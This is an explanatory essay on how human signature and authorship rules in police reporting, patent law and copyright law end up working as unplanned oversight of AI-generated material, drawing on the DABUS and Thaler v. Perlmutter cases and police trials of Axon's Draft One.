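# Human authorship and signature requirements as an accidental form of AI oversight

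## What named-human rules require and what oversight needs

A named-human rule is a legal rule under which a document, right or decision has no effect unless an identified natural person is attached to it. For example, a patent application names an inventor, a lawyer signs a court filing, an engineer seals a drawing, and a doctor signs a diagnosis. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies made most of these rules long before software could draft a contract or read an X-ray, and did not intend them as a way to supervise machines. AI systems now produce much of the material that people sign, so the rules put a person between the system and the legal effect, though that person may not examine the material.

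California's rule for police reports is a simple example. An AI system may draft the account of an incident from an officer's body-camera recording. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, in force since January 2026, that draft does not count as the officer's statement. The official report is the final version, even if its wording is the same as the draft's, and the officer signs it to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

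California's legislature wrote section 13663 with AI in mind, which is unusual among named-human rules. In Heber City, Utah, AI-drafted reports go through the same sign-off that the police department already used for all other reports. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes Draft One, one of two products the department tried, made by the police-technology company Axon. Draft One turns body-camera audio into a narrative with prompts for missing details, such as a suspect's appearance. The officer must edit or delete each prompt before continuing, and then copies the text into the department's database. By default, the report ends with an acknowledgement that the officer has reviewed it in detail, believes it matches his or her recollection, and will testify to its accuracy if needed. A department can reword the acknowledgement or turn it off.

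### Origin and responsibility

Named-human rules come in two kinds. An authorship rule requires that a person conceived the invention or created the expression. A signature rule requires a person to take responsibility for the content, whoever or whatever produced it. The signer makes a statement, called an attestation, such as that they have read the document or made a reasonable inquiry. Section 13663 is a signature rule, and an officer can comply with it without having written any of the report.

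Authorship rules and signature rules require different things of a person. Suppose a woman writes a guide to edible mushrooms. She satisfies an authorship rule even if she checked none of it and confused two species, because copyright protects what she wrote whether or not it is true. Now suppose an AI system writes the guide, and a regulator allows it to be sold only after a mycologist signs a statement that every entry is safe. The mycologist can satisfy this signature rule without writing any of the guide.

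For oversight, authorship and signature rules differ mainly in when they involve a person. An authorship rule involves a person in making the work. People who have closely shaped something tend to know it well, but the rule doesn't require them to review the result. A signature rule involves a person at the end, when there is a finished text to examine. If these rules do lead people to oversee AI, signature rules are more likely to have that effect.

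### What the formalities were for

Lawyers call a required signature, seal or witness a formality. The classic account of why legal systems have formalities is "Consideration and Form", a 1941 article by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. It examines the rule that a promise binds only if the person making it gets something in return (the "consideration"), even if it is worth almost nothing. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, explains that a formality puts hardly any limit on what people may promise. It fixes what they have to do to make the promise enforceable, and those who skip it suffer "the sanction of nullity", however plain their intentions were. Named-human rules constrain AI through the same sanction, because the output has no legal effect without the person.

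Fuller gave three reasons for imposing such requirements. The first is evidence, because a signed paper shows a court who agreed and to what. The second is caution, because the ceremony of signing makes people think before they commit. The third, which Fuller called the channelling function, is that a formality clearly distinguishes promises that courts will enforce from those they will not, so people can plan accordingly.

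Caution comes closest to review but still falls short of it. Fuller had in mind a person who pauses to consider whether they really want to make a commitment. An officer with a machine-written report has to check whether its factual statements are correct, and could take the decision to sign very seriously but still miss a wrong street name.

Later accounts of signatures are no more demanding, and the two described here do not include having read the document. Article 7 of the United Nations Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template that countries can adopt, treats an electronic method as a signature if it identifies a person and indicates that person's approval of the information. Castellani's *Introduction to the law of electronic signatures*, a presentation from the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, lists the basic functions of a handwritten signature as identifying a person,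 associating that person with a document's content, and attesting to an intention to be bound.

In the English case *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), a buyer signed an order form without carefully reading it, and one of its clauses freed the seller from all liability. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, in the absence of fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer, and it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". In a later case, which Trans-Lex reproduces, a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it excluded all liability. The judge regarded this as an innocent misrepresentation. This narrow exception can protect a signer who was misled about the document, but not one who merely failed to read it. The rule makes sense for contracts because the other party can rely on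 the signature without asking what the signer read or understood. It also means that a signature can be fully effective in contract law even if the signer reviewed nothing. An attestation like the California officer's is different because the signer states that a review took place.

Authorship rules were also meant to allocate rights. Someone has to own the patent or copyright, and the chain of ownership usually starts with the inventor or author.

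Fuller's functions may not explain where formalities came from. In *Gifts, Bargains, and Form*, Baron (1989) traced the history of the rules for gifts and wills, including some laid down by English statutes of 1540 and 1677, and found it hard to connect their origins with the reasons twentieth-century writers gave for them. In Baron's view, formalities may well perform these functions, but lawmakers do not seem to have adopted them for that reason. The history of wills does not establish why the engineer's seal or the doctor's signature came to be required, but it does show how a legal requirement can acquire a useful effect that nobody planned. Any supervision of AI by the older named-human rules is accidental in this sense.

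Accidental effects are also easy to lose. In the 1990s, the drafters of the United Nations Model Law on Electronic Commerce had to decide how to treat offers and acceptances that computers generate "without immediate human intervention", as the guide to the law puts it. Some countries doubted whether such messages expressed anybody's intent. The drafters wanted to promote trade, so they confirmed that electronic messages can form a contract, but they let each country keep formalities it thought necessary to protect certain parties or warn them of particular risks. Countries could state and defend those reasons. When a formality produces some checking of AI output only by accident, nobody has such a reason ready to defend it once it starts to look like an obstacle.

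### When a signature amounts to oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally": an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them for it and give them a place in its structure. Taken strictly, this definition rules out accidental oversight. But a named-human rule does part of the assigning. It picks out an individual, often one with professional training, though seldom with training in how AI drafts go wrong. It remains unclear whether the other things that oversight needs happen to be present when that person signs.

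Gaube and colleagues divide those needs into two groups. To monitor an AI system, people must have the relevant information, notice the signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, along with an intervention that is feasible given the time, effort and cost. For someone with a document and a pen this comes down to five conditions. Review is substantive only if the signer has:

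- the information needed to find an error,
- the competence to recognise it,
- the time to look for it,
- the authority to refuse to sign, and
- a reason to look.

A signature without substantive review is a nominal sign-off, or in ordinary speech a rubber stamp.

Police officers have better information for checking a draft than most signers do, because they were at the scene and can replay the recording. But David Ferguson, who directs the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told The Park Record that an officer who reads the AI's version may absorb it into memory, much as witnesses do when they compare notes. The officer would then be checking the draft against a recollection that the draft had helped to form. Ferguson had no measurements to support this worry, but it applies to anyone who reads an AI's answer before forming their own.

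Competence is harder to judge than it looks, because writing a good report and finding the mistake in a fluent one are different skills. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that a database returns nothing when no record matches, whereas a language model always returns something. The tone of the output doesn't show whether the content has any support. Some errors are obvious. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, passed on a second-hand story about a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. A reader is much more likely to miss a plausible sentence that nobody at the scene said.

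The best evidence from policing is about how long reports take. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Chief Sever says that a report that could once take an hour now takes about ten minutes. This estimate does not by itself show that officers are skimming, since reading is quicker than writing and ten minutes may be enough for a short report. Ferguson was more concerned about officers discovering that a report can take thirty seconds.

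Two trials elsewhere suggest that careful reading uses up much of the time the software saves. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, gave Draft One to six deputies for 90 days with an optional setting turned on that inserts obvious errors into every draft. Deputies had to find and correct these errors before they could continue. According to The Park Record, the setting forced them to read the drafts but made the time savings less impressive. The office was unwilling to use Draft One without the setting, and chose not to continue. (Heber City had the setting off, and Sever had not known it existed.) In Manchester, New Hampshire, Techdirt reports, police compared officers with and without the software and found no improvement in how long reports took to file, although most officers who had it believed it had made them faster. Those officers spent the time removing irrelevant material,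 fixing inaccuracies and adding missing facts.

Six deputies are a small sample, and noticing a planted error shows that someone is reading at all, which is easier than catching a subtle mistake. Still, both trials support the same conclusion. When a department reports very large savings, it is reasonable to ask how much comes from reduced typing and how much from skipped review.

A police officer can rewrite the draft or throw it away, so authority is not much of a problem there. In other workplaces it may be the condition that fails. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An employee who has to sign but isn't allowed to hold up the queue is in that position.

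Signers also need a reason to check what they sign, and that depends heavily on what happens to those who don't. Sever expected supervisors and the records department to catch faulty reports, and said that officers who kept failing to review their drafts would face discipline and possibly dismissal. Extra readers can help, but they can also make each other feel less responsible. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. They did so only on paper, and it is an open question how far the finding holds for a sergeant countersigning a patrol officer's report.

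Even a signer who meets all five conditions may defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Even a diligent person can read every line of a draft and still resolve each doubt in the draft's favour.

### Four questions for any rule

Chaturvedi and colleagues examined 122 primary studies and found that writers on AI accountability often invoke human oversight without saying who does the reviewing, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. The term "required signature" can be just as vague unless the writer also specifies what triggers the rule, what the person attests, who verifies the attestation, and what happens if it is false.

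Section 13663 applies when an officer or other agency member generates a police report wholly or partly with AI, whether from camera recordings or from the officer's dictation. The officer must verify that the facts are true and correct. This is a stronger attestation than Draft One's default wording, which covers only the officer's belief that the report matches his or her recollection.

Section 13663 makes it possible to check whether the officer did the review, though it appoints nobody to do so. The agency must keep the AI's first draft, along with a record of who used the system and which footage went into it, for as long as it keeps the official report. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the bill, argued that this would let defence lawyers, judges and police supervisors see which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. The version of Draft One that Heber City tested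 did not keep the first draft, so a reader of the finished report could not tell whether the officer had corrected a dozen errors or none. A saved draft is still imperfect evidence, since an officer may read a good draft closely and find nothing to change, but an obvious error repeated word for word in the signed report is hard to explain if the officer read the draft closely.

Section 13663 contains no penalty for a false signature. Any consequence has to come from elsewhere, such as the department's own discipline or a defence lawyer who has the first draft.

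## Patents: naming a human inventor

A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. The application must name the inventor, who is often not the owner, since employers usually own what their engineers invent at work. The requirement is an authorship rule, so the named person does not vouch for the invention's safety. Disputes about inventorship are usually between people who want the credit or the money, but Stephen Thaler, an American developer of AI systems, brought a series of cases over whether a machine could be named as the inventor.

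### The DABUS cases

Thaler owns an AI system called DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science". In late 2018 he applied for UK patents on a food or drink container with a fractal wall and on a light beacon for emergencies. US applications followed in July 2019. Thaler told the patent offices that he had invented neither. By his account, DABUS had received only general training in the field, had come up with both ideas on its own and had recognised that they were new. He and his lawyers, who included Ryan Abbott, a professor at the University of Surrey, wanted patent offices around the world to accept that an AI system can invent and that its owner can hold the patent. (Thaler brought a parallel case over copyright.)

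On his US patent applications, Thaler wrote in the space for the inventor's last name that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He supplied the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. The US Patent and Trademark Office refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld the refusal based on the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, and that word ordinarily means a human being. It also uses "himself" and "herself" for inventors but never "itself". Inventors must swear to what they believe, and the court found nothing in the record to show that an AI system can form beliefs. The court did not decide whether a person who invents with the help of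 AI can get a patent.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the court held that this must be a natural person. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The right to a patent begins with a human inventor and may pass to an employer or a buyer, so without a human inventor there is no right to pass on. Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, noted that nobody had investigated whether DABUS produced the inventions. He added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

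In Germany, Thaler offered the courts several versions of the form. The German Federal Court of Justice (2024) rejected the versions that named DABUS as the inventor or left the inventor out. It also rejected one that named Thaler but added a note to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because this left it unclear who the inventor was. It accepted a version that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The judges treated the added words as a remark about his tools, with no legal effect. In their view, a person can be the inventor even if an AI system made the main contribution, as long as the person's contribution significantly influenced the overall result. They did not decide what sort of contribution is enough, but listed possibilities ranging from merely owning the system to choosing its training data, starting the search, or selecting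 among its results.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as the inventor in June 2025, although he had said for years that he was not. In *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), the court required an inventor to contribute to the AI process and recognise that there is an invention. Thaler met this test because he had trained DABUS, given it data, and recognised its output as something he could patent.

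English judges held Thaler to his earlier statements. Two days after losing in the Supreme Court, he filed a new form for a related application, naming himself as the inventor. In an attachment, he repeated that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dismissed his appeal against the refusal. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the court found the new form "obviously defective" because of what he had said before. The judge refused permission to appeal that November, according to NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025).

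The European Patent Office (2026) reached a similar result. Its board of appeal agreed with the German court that an invention developed with AI can have a human inventor, and looked for a person who had made a causal contribution. But Thaler had again combined a form naming himself with an attachment crediting DABUS, and the board held that this did not clearly designate anyone. Shortly before the hearing, he offered a form with only his name on it, but the board refused to admit it.

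South Africa is the exception, as it accepted an application that named DABUS as the inventor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attributes this to the country's basic, formal application requirements. Courts elsewhere agree that the form must name a human, but they disagree about how little that person can have done and how much the applicant can say about the machine.

### Conception in US law

The US test is more demanding than the German one, at least on paper. It requires conception, which means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains what this involves, drawing on earlier court decisions.

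First, the person needs a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or a research plan. Someone who wants a container that is easier to grip has not conceived one. The person must also know all the limitations of the claimed invention, which are the features listed in the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. The fractal profile of Thaler's container is one such limitation. Finally, the idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment. The inventor need not have built it, but must be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise there is no objective way to prove that the idea was complete.

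When several people work together, the test for each of them comes from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.*, a Federal Circuit case of 1998. Under the Pannu factors, a joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to reducing it to practice (making it work),
- make a contribution that is not insignificant when measured against the whole invention, and
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

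A joint inventor can therefore qualify without having had the whole idea.

In February 2024 the USPTO applied these factors to AI-assisted inventions, even those with only one human involved. The human's contribution had to meet the same standard of significance as a joint inventor's. The office withdrew this approach in November 2025, reasoning that a machine cannot be a joint inventor, so one person working with an AI system raises no question of joint inventorship. The Pannu factors now apply only when two or more people contribute to an invention. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and accepts that they may "generate ideas" while remaining tools of the person who conceived the invention.

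Lawyers mostly agree on the reason for the change. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* (2025) quotes the office's explanation that it was carrying out an executive order on American leadership in AI. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, note that both versions of the guidance rest on the same Federal Circuit decisions. They see a change of emphasis under a new administration, with examiners encouraged to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

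Read literally, though, the new test could be harder to pass for someone working alone with an AI system. Contributing a significant share of the idea might have satisfied the Pannu factors, whereas a sole inventor must have conceived all of it. The comparison with laboratory equipment suggests an easier test, but an AI system, unlike a microscope, can propose a solution. The 2025 guidance does not explain how to tell whether a person who accepts that solution has conceived it.

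Some lawyers have tried to draw that line by looking at prompts. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports on an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody. A researcher who gives the system genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions can argue that the AI merely carried out instructions. A researcher who asks for every possible treatment in all the cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. No court has confirmed the firm's advice. The USPTO's guidance does not bind the courts either, and they have yet to rule on its approach.

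### From the inventor's oath to a lawsuit

Each US inventor signs an oath or declaration that they believe they are, alone or with others, the "original inventor" of something the application claims. It concerns only where the idea came from. A knowingly false declaration is a crime in the United States, and Thaler gave this as one reason for the attachments he sent to the European Patent Office.

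Two further duties apply while the application is pending. The inventors, their patent attorney or agent, and others substantively involved owe the USPTO a duty of candour and must disclose what they know to be material to patentability. The attorney or agent who signs a paper also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual statements have support, much as a lawyer does under Rule 11 when filing in court. Neither duty requires routine disclosure of how the inventor used AI. But an attorney who knows that no human conceived the invention would struggle to justify staying silent, because such an invention cannot have a valid inventor.

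Patent examiners do little to check whether the named inventor is the real one. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named are the actual inventors. It tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but this doesn't catch applicants who put a human's name on a machine's idea. The European Patent Office also does not verify whether the designation of inventor is accurate, and the German Federal Court of Justice held that the German office is in principle not responsible for checking it. In Britain, according to the UK Supreme Court, the bar is deliberately low because the office lacks the resources to investigate every applicant's statement.

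Lord Kitchin asked the British office's barrister, Stuart Baran, what would have happened if Thaler had simply named himself as the inventor. Baran replied that the office would have done nothing. It does not ask whether a colleague was the real inventor, or even whether the named person exists. "We don't check the electoral roll," Baran said, in an exchange that the High Court of England and Wales later quoted.

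Any real test of who invented something therefore comes later, if at all. In Britain and Germany, people who believe they are the true inventors can ask for a correction to the record or claim the rights. This works when an employer leaves out a junior engineer, because the engineer has a reason to complain. When an AI system is left out, usually nobody has a reason to complain, because the system has no interest in the matter and its owner is usually the applicant.

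In the United States, a company accused of infringing a patent has a strong reason to investigate whether a human conceived the invention, because it can argue that the patent is invalid if no human did. 商傳媒 reports Nixon Peabody's warning that these defences may become common, and that using public AI tools can leave records which the other side can obtain. Citing *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the firm also warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did conceive. Buyers may also start to scrutinise inventorship. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that doubt about who invented something is a separate risk that should lower the value of AI-assisted inventions. Both pressures apply mainly to patents that someone thinks are worth suing over or buying.

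### An algorithm found without human input

In October 2026, an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a new algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Claude's algorithm refuted it by running in 2^o(n) time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

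*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model found the core algorithm on October 16 with "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics, but suppose it did and Anthropic had to name an inventor.

Someone presumably gave the model the problem or set it running, but that is not conception, because wanting a faster algorithm is only a goal. A human can contribute little even when they send many prompts. In another project, related to the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. After that, Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as variants of "keep going". Sumner's persistence may have affected the outcome, but none of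 these messages contained any part of the solution.

The researchers who improved the 3-SAT paper have a better claim to being inventors, if they came to understand the algorithm. The USPTO looks at whether a person has a complete idea of the invention, and someone who has studied the algorithm closely might pass that part of the test. Inventors may also take ideas from books, advisers and, according to the guidance, AI systems.

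Even so, understanding the output afterwards is probably not conception. The definition concerns the *formation* of the idea in the inventor's mind, and the oath is about being the *original* inventor. If a colleague had found the algorithm and explained it to the researchers, the colleague would be the inventor. There seems to be no reason to treat the researchers as inventors because the explanation came from a machine instead. US plant patent law supports this view, since an applicant must have contributed to creating the new plant, not just noticed that it was unique and reproduced it. No court has applied this reasoning to an AI system's output, so some doubt remains.

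The 3-SAT paper's record page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". If nobody understood the whole algorithm when Anthropic filed, nobody could say they knew every limitation of a patent claim covering all of it. Under US law, the algorithm would then have no inventor. A person who later devised an improvement could claim that improvement, but not the original algorithm.

The German and Swiss tests could give a different answer. The German Federal Court of Justice relied on the view that no existing system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence. That premise still holds here, because the statement "no human input" describes only the search, and people spent years building and training Claude. The court left open whether building a system or starting its search is enough to make someone an inventor. If training is enough, Anthropic could name much the same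 people as inventors of very different things, whether or not they had looked at any of them, because the same training contributes to everything Claude produces. The Swiss requirement to recognise the invention would at least make someone read part of the result.

### Understanding an invention and checking it

The US test therefore does more for oversight than the German or Swiss one. If a company takes conception seriously, somebody has to understand every feature of a claim before signing. A second article on Mondaq, about the 2025 guidance, recommends ensuring that at least one human conceived each claimed limitation. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises asking inventors whether they used AI and, if they did, collecting the prompts that show what they contributed. A company that did this would learn quite early if its staff couldn't explain an invention.

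A person can explain an invention without having checked it. Suppose an AI system designs a container like Thaler's. The inventor must know how the pits and bulges on the inside of the wall correspond to those on the outside, but conception does not require finding out whether the material contaminates food or whether the pits trap bacteria. Conception can be complete before anyone has made a container. Food regulators may test the product later, but they learn nothing about its safety from the inventor's signature.

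The 3-SAT algorithm shows even more clearly that knowing a result is true differs from understanding it. Humans understand only parts of the result, but readers can rely on it because Anthropic formalised the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. An inventorship rule would not have improved that check, though it might have helped people understand more of the result.

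### Why applicants stay silent about AI

Thaler's applications failed in Britain largely because he said DABUS was the inventor. The office would have raised no objection if he had named himself and not mentioned DABUS. Lord Justice Birss made this point during the earlier appeal in 2021, saying that none of the problems would have arisen if Thaler "was not such an obsessive" and had named himself, as ITPro reports in *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*.

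IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) says that Thaler was apparently the victim of his own honesty, and that other applicants are "certainly" naming humans for inventions that AI made. The second claim is plausible, but no one can confirm it from the public register, because an application that names an engineer looks the same whether the engineer worked out the solution or copied it from a chatbot, and patent offices don't ask which. The claim is good evidence that patent specialists see how easy this would be, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

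Professional advice also tends to obscure the use of AI. Morgan Lewis (2025), a US law firm, tells companies to document the human contribution and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. Documenting the human contribution helps oversight because it creates a record that a court could examine, but that record stays in the company's files. California requires police departments to keep the AI's first draft, but the patent rules described here place no similar duty on applicants.

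US procedure can remove a disclosure of AI involvement that an applicant made abroad. If a foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the USPTO requires the matching US application to list only the person. If the foreign application names an AI system alone, the USPTO will not let the US application claim its earlier filing date.

### The argument for naming the AI

Ryan Abbott argued Thaler's US appeal on the ground that AI-generated inventions should be patentable, to encourage innovation and public disclosure. A company that cannot patent what its AI system invents may keep it secret, and the public then loses the description a patent would have published. The concern about secrecy has some support in practice, as 商傳媒 reports that Nixon Peabody advises considering trade secret protection when an invention has no clear human inventor.

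The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and held that they could not override the text of the Patent Act. Thaler also relied on the US Constitution's aim of promoting "the progress of science and the useful arts". The court replied that this clause gives Congress the power to legislate, and that Congress had used that power to pass a statute limited to human inventors. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged that advances in AI make the policy questions more pressing, but treated them as separate from the meaning of the 1977 Act. Both courts left it to legislatures to decide whether the law should change.

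The German court and the European Patent Office give a more practical reply, that there is little need to name a machine because some human will have contributed and can hold the patent. This is convincing when an engineer guides the system and selects from its results, but much less so for something like the 3-SAT algorithm, where naming a human would protect the owner's investment but give little information about who had the idea.

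Naming the AI would at least let competitors, regulators and courts see which inventions deserve a closer look. But nobody would be assigned to look, and if the machine's name replaced the human's, nobody would have to understand the claims. Applicants could instead name a responsible human and separately disclose what the AI did. Germany already allows a version of this, since Thaler's accepted form mentions DABUS, but the disclosure is voluntary and gives the applicant no legal advantage.

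## Copyright: claiming a human author

Copyright gives the author of a book, picture or song the exclusive right to copy and sell it. The right arises as soon as the author creates the work. In the United States, registration is optional, but owners generally have to register a domestic work before they can sue over it. Applicants name the author on the registration form, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register works that no human created.

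As with patents, the named person claims to be the source of the work but does not vouch for its contents. The sanction is milder than the one for police reports. A publisher can still sell a book that no human wrote, but cannot use copyright to stop anyone from copying it.

### Thaler's copyright case

Stephen Thaler, who tried to patent the inventions of DABUS, also applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Judge Millett (2025) held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author.

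The Act does not define "author", so Millett worked out the meaning from the provisions that use the word. Copyright belongs first to the author, who must therefore be able to hold property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. By contrast, the Act treats machines as tools that their owners maintain and repair.

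Some human authors also lack these attributes. Millett accepted that an author need not have children or a domicile, and that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyright. She relied on the provisions taken together and on history. The Copyright Office formally adopted a human-authorship requirement in 1973, and the court inferred that Congress accepted that requirement when it passed the Act three years later.

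Companies can count as authors of what their employees make, and Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. The court replied that the Act only allows an employer to be "considered the author", and that a human still has to create the work.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, a requirement that would limit what Congress could change. Nor did it decide whether Thaler was the author on the ground that he had built and used the machine, because he raised that argument too late. The court did not need to say how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place.

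Millett wrote that the rule requires only that the author be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A commentary titled *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on the Wolters Kluwer legal blogs concludes that the requirement will have little practical effect, because applicants can name the AI's user. That is probably too strong, because the Copyright Office has also refused claims that named a human, and the court declined to say whether those refusals were right.

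### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts dates from its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare will probably get one, but the AI system chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the user has supplied only the idea.

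The Office kept this position in a longer report in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. In the accompanying notice, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it says that copyright can protect AI output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

The report draws on disputes between people over authorship. In one, a nonprofit commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, and the court held that these did not make the nonprofit a joint author. In another, a person who told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps was the author, because the printer's work amounted to transcription. A prompt would make its writer an author only if the AI system's part were as mechanical as the printer's.

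The Office tested a prompt of its own on Gemini, Google's chatbot, asking for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about lighting and style. Gemini produced the cat but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also added details the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's colouring and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

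One prompt tried in January 2025 is weak evidence about later systems, and the Office limited its conclusion to the technology then available. Better systems can presumably get the wood right. But even a system that followed every word of the prompt would determine the cat's breed, because the prompt does not mention it. Following prompts more closely therefore does not remove the Office's main objection.

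People who work seriously with image generators often revise their prompts hundreds of times. One group told the Copyright Office that this was no different from a painter reworking a canvas until it looks right, while the Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild and added that copyright does not reward effort. The roulette comparison fits a user who repeats a request until a good picture appears, but it fits less well when each prompt corrects a particular feature of the last picture.

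Other commenters mentioned Jackson Pollock, who did not control exactly where his paint landed, and wildlife photographers, who cannot decide when an animal walks into the frame. In the Office's view, authorship depends on control over how the work is made, not on whether the result is predictable. Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied the paint with his own movements, and a photographer chooses the angle, location and exposure. The Office takes this to exclude prompts, but three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a prompt should be enough if it specifies the details of an image.

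### What does count

A person can still hold copyright in a work made with AI if they select and arrange the material creatively, modify it, or start from something of their own that remains visible in the result. The copyright covers only the human part.

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with text by a human and pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office ended up registering the text and the way the author selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. On this view, someone could copy a single picture without infringing the author's copyright, but not whole pages.

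The artist Kris Kashtanova did better with *Rose Enigma*, a single image. Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The Office registered the result because the outline of the mask, the facial features and the arrangement of the stems were still clearly recognisable. It excluded from the registration what the system had added, such as the realistic lips and the lighting.

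Ankit Sahni also started with his own work, a photograph of a sunset. He used an AI tool called RAGHAV to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and chose the strength of the effect. When the U.S. Copyright Office asked about the image, *Suryast*, he sent a 17-page description of the process. The Office refused registration, finding that he had too little creative control and that his photograph was not clearly enough visible in the result. *Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* suggest that the outcome can depend on how much of the original an examiner can still see.

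Two lawsuits are testing these limits. Jason Allen made the award-winning picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and then edited it in Photoshop. *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Allen told the Copyright Office he had entered prompts at least 624 times but kept the prompts confidential. He would not disclaim the AI-generated material, so the Office refused to register the picture. He sued in Colorado in September 2024.

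Allen accuses the Office of a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that he could have registered his Photoshop edits if he had disclaimed the rest. When the law firm Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) in late May 2026, both sides had finished their written arguments, but *Allen v. Perlmutter* was still undecided.

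Sahni filed his own suit in California on 8 May 2026. He argues that the Office applied a blanket rule without properly considering what he did. The legal blog IP & Media Law Updates points out in *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) that a win for either man might only require the Office to look more closely at the facts of each case. Even that could change what applicants have to show, because the Office cannot judge how far 624 prompts shaped a picture without reading at least some of them.

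### Registering a book with AI pictures

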